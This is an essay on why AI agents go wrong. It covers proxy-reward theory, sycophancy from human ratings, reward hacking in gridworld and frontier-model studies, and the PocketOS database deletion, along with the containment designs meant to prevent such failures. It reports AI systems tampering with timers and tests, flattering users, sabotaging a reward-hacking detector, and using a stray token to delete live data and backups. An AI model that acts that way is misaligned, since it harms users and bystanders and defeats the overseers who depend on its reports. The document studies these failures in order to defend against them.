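A coding agent's reward may depend on how many tests its program passes but not on what happens to a colleague's files. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this kind of omission. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources mean they cannot all increase at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

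If the robot's changes settle at some final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest value there. Otherwise, the robot could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes.

A two-attribute example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on the same model, puts numbers on this. Call the attributes x and y. For an agent, x might be progress on the task and y the care it takes of other people's data. The true value is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and resources require that

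2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The proxy counts only x. The table follows one possible path from a starting point where both attributes are 3.

| Stage | x (the proxy) | y (omitted) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| First trade-off | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Further trade-off | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

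The highest possible true value is about 6.64, with x and y both about 3.32. At first the proxy and the true value rise together, because there are spare resources. After that, each small gain in x requires a larger cut in y, and the last step lowers y by one unit to raise x by 0.08.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which such losses can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. If y in the example could fall to −10, the robot would end with a true value of about −5.7 instead of 4.25. The second condition matters for design because a backup or an enforced limit on deletion sets a minimum level for what the proxy omits, so the same faulty goal does less damage.

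Neth objects that an omitted attribute may have a high floor, in which case optimizing the proxy can leave people better off than before. If the example had started with x and y both at 2, the true value would have risen from 4 to 4.25. The first condition also rules out any measure of value that has a worst possible level, though proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes the simpler condition that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that any achievable world in which it fell to its minimum would be worse than the present one. If this condition holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. This argument concerns the long run and does not establish how soon the decline begins.

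Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, the robot must hold every omitted attribute at its present value. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, and in the table the robot would stop at 6.58, close to the best possible result. But the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. Researchers have tried to approximate it with penalties for changing the world too much.

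In the second remedy, a person revises the proxy at regular intervals so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement only if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and does not obstruct the revisions. If the robot might waste resources, the only instruction that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best achievable state.

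Neth objects that choosing the right attributes to include requires measuring them, and people use proxies because they cannot measure them. He suggests a weaker version, in which the system pursues the best available proxy while people watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop it when they get worse. This may not reach the best outcome, and it still depends on somebody noticing the decline and on the system letting itself be stopped.

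A proxy can go wrong even when it includes the final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that give a little credit for an intermediate step as if it were valuable in itself. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward but is followed by a long stretch of low reward. Staying at the intermediate step earns more on average, so the agent never moves on. A coding agent that earns credit for each test it writes could similarly keep writing tests instead of finishing the task.

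### Why raters reward agreement

If raters like agreement, training a model to optimize for their ratings is likely to make it sycophantic. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarizes a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants across several writing tasks. They also found that, in recorded preferences, people tended to favour answers that matched their views over accurate ones. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), some of this evidence came from comparison data Anthropic had published, and optimizing for predicted preferences sometimes made answers less truthful.

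This can happen even if raters don't value flattery. Suppose raters make 100 comparisons, each between an answer that supports their view and one that contradicts it, and they always prefer the supporting answer. If their view is right in 70 comparisons and wrong in 30, the correct answer matches their choice 70 times, while the answer that agrees with them matches it all 100 times. A reward model that learns to predict their choices will learn to reward agreement. Hiring ten times as many raters would produce the same pattern in 1,000 comparisons.

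*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* proposes a related way that preferences could become sycophancy. A person may dislike an answer because it is wrong or because it is uncomfortable to read, and a single score does not distinguish between the two reasons. Sharma and colleagues' results do not test this hypothesis.

Later researchers have measured several kinds of deference. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In the same year, Cheng and colleagues found that models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the user presented. Others have measured how readily a model changes its position when the user argues with it. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly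 on another, so designers have no single rate of sycophancy to use in a risk calculation.

It is also unclear which part of training increases sycophancy most. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier work had not separated the effect of the learned reward from that of the method used to optimize it. It proposes changing training so that agreement with the user's stance cannot increase, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would have produced. This would not remove sycophancy that the model already had.

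### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and restored an earlier version.

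OpenAI had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company says that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was a reasonable signal to try, because a thumbs-down often indicates a real fault. But according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

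OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that the company's offline tests missed the problem and that it had not explicitly asked its testers to look for sycophancy, though some of them felt that the model was slightly "off". OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which some users receive the new version and others the old one, and went ahead because users reacted positively to the update.

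The A/B tests were poor at detecting this fault because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that has learned to win users' immediate approval will do well on a test of immediate approval. The testers' unease came from a different kind of judgment, and OpenAI gave it less weight than the numbers.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret advice they liked at first. But long-term satisfaction is another proxy, and a person may remain satisfied with an assistant that never corrects them. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affects the whole industry and has no easy fix.

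OpenAI limited the damage because it had kept the earlier model and could switch back to it within days, but it could not undo what people had already done on the newer model's advice.

### From agreement to a dangerous action

A user can still reject a bad answer from an overly agreeable chat assistant, but an agent with the same tendency may act on a bad answer before anyone can reject it.

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new system and finds an old table in the way. It asks, "Should I export the table first, or just delete it?" The busy user replies, "Sounds good." The reply doesn't choose either option, but an agent that tends to defer may treat it as permission to carry on, and deleting the table is the quickest way to do so. A phrase such as "do whatever it takes" is riskier because it could seem to authorize almost anything, including actions the user has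 never imagined.

Deferring to a user's false belief can do the same harm. Suppose the user says that db-2 is only a test database, but the agent has just seen this morning's customer orders in it. The agent has good reason to object, but a sycophantic agent may accept the user's description and wipe the database. Or it may object once and then give in when the user replies impatiently, much as chat models abandon correct answers under pressure.

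Training can encourage such choices even if the raters are careful. A rater might compare an agent that stopped to ask a question with one that guessed and finished the job. If the guess was right, as it usually will be, the second agent looks better. If it was wrong, the harm may fall on a colleague who took no part in the rating, or may appear only weeks later, in which case the ratings don't reflect it. The studies of sycophancy described above mainly concern what models write, so it is still unclear how often deference leads to a destructive action.

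### Text gridworlds and the gap between two rewards

Reward hacking is hard to study in commercial systems because outsiders cannot see the true reward or repeat the training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) instead adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid (Leike et al., 2017). The 2026 version shows the grid as text so that a language model can play.

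In five of the nine puzzles, the agent receives an *observed reward* while the researchers also keep a *hidden reward* that reflects what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent collects points for crossing arrows on a circular track, but the designer wants it to complete laps. In Absent Supervisor, the shorter route carries a penalty that disappears from the observed reward when the supervisor is away. The designer wants the same behaviour whether or not the supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket that makes all the tomatoes appear watered.

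Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without further training. Each model played 100 rounds of each puzzle, with up to 50 steps per round. The prompt showed the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal, the rewards or the safety rule. The table gives average scores for two of the models.

| Puzzle | GPT-5-mini: observed | GPT-5-mini: hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: hidden |
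|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth over a single arrow. It noted the repetition in its reasoning but continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and came close to the highest possible hidden score.

A good hidden score did not always reflect good judgment. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, about the maximum, because it mistook the tile that switched it off for an object to collect and walked onto it.

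The models had to guess what the designer wanted, so some of their low scores may reflect an unclear task. Çağatan and Zhao checked this in Boat Race by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They emphasize that it still did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no such instruction. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, which suggests that ambiguity explains much of it.

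The training experiments give clearer evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Before training, all four scored near the bottom on both rewards, and the gap between the two scores appeared only later. The training method, GRPO, runs several attempts from the same starting point and makes the model more likely to repeat those that score above the group's average.

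In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models both learned to step back and forth over one arrow. Their observed reward reached about 22, close to the 24 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by completing laps, but their hidden reward ended near zero. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one, though Çağatan and Zhao stopped these expensive runs before the scores had fully settled.

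They attribute the result to the models' initial competence. A language model can read the grid and find a nearby source of reward almost at once, so its attempts soon resemble one another. GRPO learns from differences between attempts, so if none of them completes a lap, it cannot reinforce doing so, and the model becomes locked into its first successful strategy.

Several standard remedies failed. Scoring individual steps as well as whole attempts made no difference, and neither did letting the model see ten past steps instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the unsafe strategy in Absent Supervisor. A mild reward for randomness had little effect, and a stronger one made the model's output incoherent.

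More exploration might not have solved Absent Supervisor, because the observed reward is the wrong proxy for the designer's goal. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route, so a model that tried both would still learn to take the shortcut. By contrast, training worked well on Distributional Shift, a puzzle in which the observed reward matches the designer's goal. These puzzles are small grids, and Çağatan and Zhao leave whether the results carry over to coding agents for future work.

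### Reward hacking in frontier models and its spread

Coding models do hack their rewards outside such puzzles. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, describes, among other examples, a model that was supposed to speed up a program but tampered with the timer to make the program appear fast. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of runs by OpenAI's o3 on a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a broader set. It suggested that this was partly because o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 whether this kind of behaviour matched the user's intentions, o3 answered that it did not, so stating the goal more clearly would probably not have been enough to prevent the hacking.

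In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers investigated whether learning to cheat on tests leads a model to other misconduct. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to make the program exit with a success signal before any test could fail.

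After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the researchers had not trained it to. It cooperated with malicious characters in test scenarios and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on chat-like requests made it behave well in chats, but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent.

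Preventing the cheating stopped the spread, and so did more varied safety training. A third remedy was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. This suggests that the spread depends on both the behaviour and what the model learns that behaviour means.

The researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that misconduct can spread in this way but not how often it would in ordinary training. The main implication for designers is that a badly chosen reward can produce a model that works against its safeguards, not just an overeager one. A few good conversations with the model are not enough to rule that out.

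### Errors in a reward that do little harm

Shang and colleagues divide errors in a proxy reward into harmful, harmless and helpful ones. An error is usually harmless if it gives an answer a score below the model's current average, because training already moves the model away from such answers. It also does little harm if the model almost never gives that answer.

A helpful error can keep a model from settling for mediocre work. In a simplified version of their analysis, the push towards an answer depends on

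probability of the answer × (reward of the answer − average reward).

Suppose a model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 40% of the time and a useless one otherwise. With true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average reward is 0.21. Multiplying each answer's probability by how far its reward exceeds the average gives a push of 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.116 towards the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.008 towards the excellent one, so the model moves mainly towards the mediocre answer. If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the push towards it turns slightly negative, while the excellent answer still gains. Shang and colleagues accordingly warn that partial credit can slow learning when a model is much more likely to produce a partly correct answer than a fully correct one.

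Their theory assumes a single request, a simple kind of model and exact calculations of each training step, though they also report supporting experiments with language models. The guarantee about rare answers is limited, because the longer training continues, the rarer an answer must be at the start for the guarantee to hold. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers made the cheating tricks easier to find by describing them to the model beforehand. The analysis still helps developers set priorities. It is more urgent to fix an excessive reward for a trick the model already uses occasionally than a wrong reward for an answer it almost never gives.

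Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that the size of rewards matters less than what a model believes about them. In their account of sycophancy, a model can either agree with the user or correct them. The model assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a world in which people usually approve of both. It estimates θ from the responses to its own behaviour and agrees whenever the estimate exceeds 0.5.

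Suppose users approve of honest corrections 80% of the time and of agreement 60% of the time. Honesty gets more approval, so a model with correct beliefs would be honest. But a model that always agrees gets 60% approval, estimates θ at 0.6 and keeps agreeing, while one that is always honest gets 80% approval, estimates θ at 0.2 and stays honest. With these numbers, a model that starts out agreeing more than 75% of the time becomes more sycophantic.

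In this account, honesty is the only stable result when people approve of honest corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. If they approve of both less than half the time, the model swings back and forth. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six model families reproduced the boundaries their theory predicts. They recommend changing how models represent the world instead of only adjusting rewards.

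That conclusion depends heavily on assuming a single scale. Training that compares an honest answer directly with an agreeable one could show that the honest one does better, without the model having to infer one approval rate from the other. Rewards still matter in the theory, since lowering approval of agreement from 60% to 40% would make honesty the only stable result. Developers should therefore take the fairly modest step of penalizing agreement with false claims as well as rewarding honest corrections.

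### Checks that do not share the fault

Faults learned from a proxy reward tend to be systematic, and repeating a query reduces only random errors. Suppose an agent wrongly treats a vague reply as permission in 20% of cases. If its errors were independent, having it read each reply three times and act only on a unanimous "yes" would cut the error rate to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. But if all the errors come from the agent consistently misreading "sounds good", the three readings will agree and the rate will stay at 20%.

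Self-review has the same weakness when the reviewer learned from the same rewards as the agent. A reviewer trained to favour work that looks finished may approve a repair for the same reason the agent submitted it, as Kaddour and colleagues' overconfident reviewers may have done. A model from another company may be more independent, but Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, so using a different company's model is not enough. Designers should measure how often the reviewer and the agent make the same mistakes.

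A better check uses evidence that the agent's tendency to finish or to please cannot affect. The harness can look up on the server who last changed a branch instead of asking the agent whether anyone still needs it. It can also run tests that the agent can neither read nor edit. Developers should keep some measures out of training, because a measure that becomes part of the reward is no longer independent, and a model may learn to pass a monitor's checks without behaving better.

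The harness should treat consent the same way. Before a destructive action, it can require a reply that names both the action and its target, such as "delete the customer table in db-2", and reject "sounds good". This doesn't help if the user is wrong about what db-2 contains, so the harness should also show the table's latest entries with the request.

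## Limiting what the agent is able to do

A harness can require clear consent before a deletion only if it recognizes the deletion and the agent has no other way to carry it out. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent found a login credential in a file and used it to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. Several ordinary limits would have prevented the deletion, and most would have worked even if nobody had predicted what the agent would try.

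### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its database was hosted by Railway, a cloud company, on a *volume*, a unit of disk storage. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day. According to his account, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, the company's test environment, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume. It searched for an API token, which works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted the deletion of volumes. With one request to Railway, the agent deleted the volume in nine seconds. Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The newest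 backup Crane could use was three months old.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main facts. Abdelwahab writes that the token gave access to the customer's whole account and that the request deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. The agent's reason for acting is less certain. Crane quotes an explanation the agent wrote afterwards, according to which it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about what a chatbot reports about itself. A model asked to explain an action will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

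Other reports contradict Crane or one another. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources", which Crane's post doesn't mention. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) says the agent was working on live infrastructure instead of a test environment, and treats the missing months of data as permanently lost. Techzine also reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data.

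Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed that the data was restored. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Cooper said it took 30 minutes from the time he connected with Crane. By then more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion. Railway used off-site copies that it keeps in case of fire or hardware failure, but customers had little reason to count on them. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

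Recovery also came too late for the rental firms. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of them, so Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The table names a limit that would have broken the sequence at each step.

| Step | Limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to fix a mismatch by deleting a volume | Separate software that runs only the actions its rules permit |
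| It finds a token in an unrelated file | Isolated execution, with only the task's files available |
| The token works for the whole account | A token valid only for changing domains, or one that has expired |
| Work in staging reaches the live database | Separate logins for staging and live systems |
| Railway deletes the volume immediately | A waiting period before deletion |
| The backups go with it | Backups in another place, under another login |

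### Credentials and environments

Least privilege is Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a program should have only the powers its job needs. Following it requires knowing what powers a credential carries. Crane believed that his token could only manage domains, and he claimed that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers. Abdelwahab disagrees. He says Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or a single project, and that users can narrow a project token further to one environment. He concedes that the easiest way to create a token on Railway's token page gave more access than the work required.

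Both positions have merit. Railway's narrower tokens limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it can do. A token restricted to the staging environment would have prevented this deletion. But a token for managing live domains has to work in the live environment, and nothing in Abdelwahab's list suggests that a project token could change a domain there without also being able to delete a volume. Designers should look for both kinds of restriction and test them, for example by trying to delete an empty volume with the token, because a refusal is better evidence of a restriction than the token's label.

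Short-lived credentials also limit what an agent can do. A token that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in a file a week later, though the short lifetime doesn't help while the token is still valid. Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk and has the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab is wrong to claim that the connection's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

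Companies keep separate test and live environments so that mistakes in testing do not affect customers. PocketOS did this and, by Crane's account, the agent was working in the test environment. The separation failed because one token worked in both environments. It is safer to put the test environment in its own account, so that none of its credentials work on the live system. This is less convenient, because test copies drift from the live system and an agent will eventually need to look at the live one to diagnose a fault. A read-only login covers most such cases, though it still exposes whatever customer data it can read.

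### Isolated execution, spending caps and rate caps

In isolated execution, the agent's commands run inside a restricted environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, that holds only the files for the task and can reach only approved network addresses. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) who works on agent safety, describes a version for agents that run in the cloud. His examples use AWS products. Each session gets its own isolated environment, and the network blocks all traffic except to a gateway, which holds the agent's tools and applies fixed rules to every call. An agent that found a stray token in this environment could not send it to the service that accepts it unless the gateway offered a route.

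Many programmers instead run agents on their own laptops, where a command can reach every file the programmer can. An easier protection is to check before each deletion that the target is inside the project folder. *The blast radius principle* (2026), an article on commands that AI assistants generate, explains how such checks go wrong. A simple text comparison accepts "/project-backup" because it begins with "/project". A link inside the project may point to a folder outside it. Someone can also replace a folder with a link between the check and the deletion, which is the time-of-check error again. Even a check that avoids all these errors still allows the agent to delete a needed folder inside the project.

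The article also describes how a small mistake can lead an agent to delete a user's home directory. On many systems the symbol "~" stands for that directory, but only at the start of a word. If an agent puts it in the middle of an argument, a program may create a folder whose name is literally "~". During a later cleanup, the agent might reasonably propose removing this junk folder with the command `rm -rf ~`. Because the symbol is now at the start of a word, the command deletes the entire home directory. The same command does little damage in a container whose home directory holds nothing of value.

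Caps limit how much an agent can spend or how often it can act. Brooker gives a sample rule that lets an agent issue refunds of less than $500. The gateway enforces it regardless of what the agent has read or remembered. But the rule applies to each refund separately, so an agent could still issue 100 refunds of $499, totaling $49,900. Brooker also suggests allowing only one refund per order and none above the purchase price, but the sample does not implement these limits. To limit the total, something outside the agent has to track it and, for example, stop all refunds once they reach $2,000 in a day. Such caps limit the damage from repeated errors, as when an agent misunderstands a refund policy and makes the same mistake with every customer. They would not have helped PocketOS, because it lost everything in one call.

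### Delayed deletion

Before the incident, a Railway customer who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used the API, which had no such delay. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both, and it also delays the deletion of backups. As Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Railway checks that the user may delete the resource and commits the change, then a separate long-running process waits before destroying the data. That process retries automatically if something fails.

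Delayed deletion doesn't require anyone to recognize a dangerous action in advance. It protects equally well against a misread request, an outdated note about a server and a deliberate attack, as long as somebody notices in time. The delay should therefore be longer than the loss could plausibly go unnoticed. PocketOS's database went down on a Friday afternoon, and Crane knew within minutes. If an agent had deleted a table the company uses only for its monthly accounts, a 48-hour delay would have run out on Sunday afternoon, before anyone came back to work.

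The delay also has to cover every way the same data can be lost. In a later support request, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad asked for help after a command erased data inside a database. A delay on deleting volumes made no difference, because the volume that held the database was still there. Designers should also prevent the agent from skipping or shortening the delay, because an agent trying to free disk space may do so.

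Some deletions should not wait. If a password has leaked, the company needs to cancel it immediately. Customers who ask a company to erase their personal data may also have a right to have it erased promptly.

### Separating the part that proposes from the part that acts

An ordinary harness runs the tool calls that a model proposes, often in the same program that handles the conversation and with all of the user's permissions. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes splitting this program in two. The first part runs the model and can only propose actions. It has no access to files or a command line, and it can connect only to the model service and the second part. The second part, the engine, checks each proposed action and carries it out if it passes. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has long used a similar split. The part that handles messages from strangers has few permissions,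 so an attacker who takes it over gains little.

Parallax's engine has four levels of checks. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and they refuse any access to stored login keys, for example. The engine then compares the remaining actions with a list of dangerous command patterns and runs them through a small trained classifier, and either check can block an action. Some actions go on to a separate language model, which sees the proposed action but not the conversation, so that hidden instructions in the conversation cannot influence it. The last level is a person, and the engine refuses the action if nobody answers within five minutes. It also refuses if any check breaks down. Before it overwrites or deletes a local file, the engine saves a copy.

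At each startup, the agent's part of the system tries to break out of its isolation by writing a file, reading a file, opening a forbidden connection and reaching the engine's process. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start. This test takes few resources, and designers could add it to almost any isolated environment.

Fokou tested the engine by feeding it 280 harmful actions directly, as if an attacker had already taken full control of the model, and also tested it on 50 harmless actions.

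| Setting | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Strict | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

These figures are probably better than a new user would see. Fokou tested the first set of rules, found gaps, and closed them with new rules and 17 new command patterns before recording the results. Fokou did not then test the improved rules on a separate set of unfamiliar attacks. The test of harmless actions included only 50, so although none was blocked, the true rate of wrongful blocking could still be nearly 6%. The system's language model accounts for 73 of the 280 blocked attacks in the paper's breakdown, although Fokou argues that the system remains safe without it.

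The tests used attacks, so they don't measure how well the design stops honest mistakes. Fokou points out that the engine treats a deletion the same way whether an attacker or a well-meaning agent proposed it. But an honest mistake is often an action that would be proper in another context, and the reviewing model lacks that context. One of the three attacks that got through was a web request to a plausible-looking address. The request that deleted PocketOS's database was also a well-formed web request, sent to the company's real provider. A rule against deleting volumes would have stopped it, if somebody had thought to write one, and so would allowing only a short list of requests. The saved copies would not have helped, because they cover only the local machine. An agent can also write a harmful script and then run it, because the engine checks the command that starts a script but not what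 the script does.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

PocketOS had given its agent written rules. One that the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of source code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover it. A list of prohibitions in a prompt is weak in the same way as any other, because its writer has to think of everything that should be forbidden.

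An agent can also break a clearer rule. Danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* lists PocketOS beside a July 2025 incident in which an agent made by Replit, a company that sells software-building tools, destroyed a founder's production database during a code freeze. Nobody is supposed to change the system during a code freeze, which leaves little room for misreading, but the agent still had access that let it delete the data. Making the agent's database login read-only until the freeze ended would have enforced the rule. The agent would then have received an error message if it forgot or ignored the freeze and tried to delete anything.

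Software that enforces limits can have bugs. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee blamed a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is meant to stop the agent from doing anything but read until the user approves its plan. But developers can reproduce such a bug, fix it for everyone and add a test that will detect it if it returns. When a model disregards an instruction, they can rewrite the instruction and measure how often the model follows it, but they can't be sure that it will do so next time.

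Instructions are still worth writing. *The blast radius principle* recommends them as a soft layer that makes dangerous proposals rarer, with checks inside the tools to catch the rest. If they state that the agent can't delete volumes, it can also plan around the restriction instead of repeatedly running into it.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

Applying every limit to every action would make an agent slow and nearly useless. The limits an action needs depend partly on whether anyone can undo it and how far its effects spread. A *reversible action* is one that another available action can undo exactly. A *compensating action*, such as a refund, makes up for an effect that nobody can undo exactly. The table gives an example and a default treatment for each combination of reversibility and spread.

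| | Reach: the agent's own workspace | Reach: colleagues' work | Reach: live systems and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Editing a file with saved versions: allow | Changing a shared document that keeps its history: allow and notify the team | Releasing new software while keeping the old version ready: start with a few customers |
| **Can be compensated** | Renting a test server: allow up to a spending cap | Cancelling a colleague's computing job: ask its owner | Issuing a refund: cap each refund and the daily total, and ask a person above the cap |
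| **Irreversible** | Deleting a file that has no copy: move it to the trash instead | Deleting a shared branch: delay the deletion and notify its authors | Deleting a live database or emailing every customer: give the agent no access, and let it only prepare the request |

The same command can belong in different cells. The PocketOS agent apparently treated its deletion as affecting only staging, when it belonged in the bottom-right cell. The harness should therefore classify actions using facts it can look up, such as which environment a volume belongs to, instead of the agent's description. If it can't determine an action's reach, it should assume the widest.

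Many limits make an action safer. Delayed deletion lets people undo a deletion until the delay ends, and separate environments reduce how much an action can affect. These limits often take less effort than asking a person to approve each action, and people tend to approve repeated requests by reflex.

However, the actions in the first row are less safe the longer they take to undo. Railway eventually restored PocketOS's deleted data, but the rental firms had already spent a Saturday without it.

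### When blocking an action is unsafe

The strictest treatment in the table is to refuse, which is safe only if doing nothing is safe. That is true of most file deletions, but it may not be true when an agent is halfway through moving a database and the company's website is offline until the move finishes. If a limit stops the agent there, customers still can't use the site and some records may exist in two places.

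Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, take this problem from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft. They define a *margin*, which is the distance from failure. For a car this might be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a negative margin means that the car has hit it. The safety value of a situation is

V = the largest, over all possible ways of acting from now on, of the smallest margin that occurs.

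If V is negative, nothing the agent does can prevent failure. The guardrail estimates what V would be after each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is positive, the guardrail allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the action it estimates to be safest, whereas an ordinary guardrail would only block the proposed one.

One of their examples shows why looking ahead is necessary. A shopping agent had seven items in its cart, costing $469.89, and could remove five before checkout to get below a $50 budget. An unprotected model, Llama-3.1-8B, began by removing items that cost $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so a check on whether each step brought it closer to the budget would have approved all three. But the third removal made failure certain. The remaining items cost $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99, so with two removals left, the cheapest pair the agent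 could keep came to $50.99.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, as the guardrail on the outcomes of simulated runs. When it drove a simulated car through obstacles by itself, it reached the goal in 77% of runs. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached it in 40%, and a guardrail with exact knowledge of the car's position reached it in 85%. When the trained guardrail protected three other models that were driving, it raised the success rate of all three. A guardrail that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it intervened. The car reached the goal no more often than it did without a guardrail.

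In another test, the guardrail could only give advice to a simulated human driver, who failed in 55% of runs without it and 25% with it. With a simulated driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the failure rate fell much less, from 68% to 57%. The researchers gave the guardrail the correct manoeuvre in these tests, so the results measure how well it persuaded the driver.

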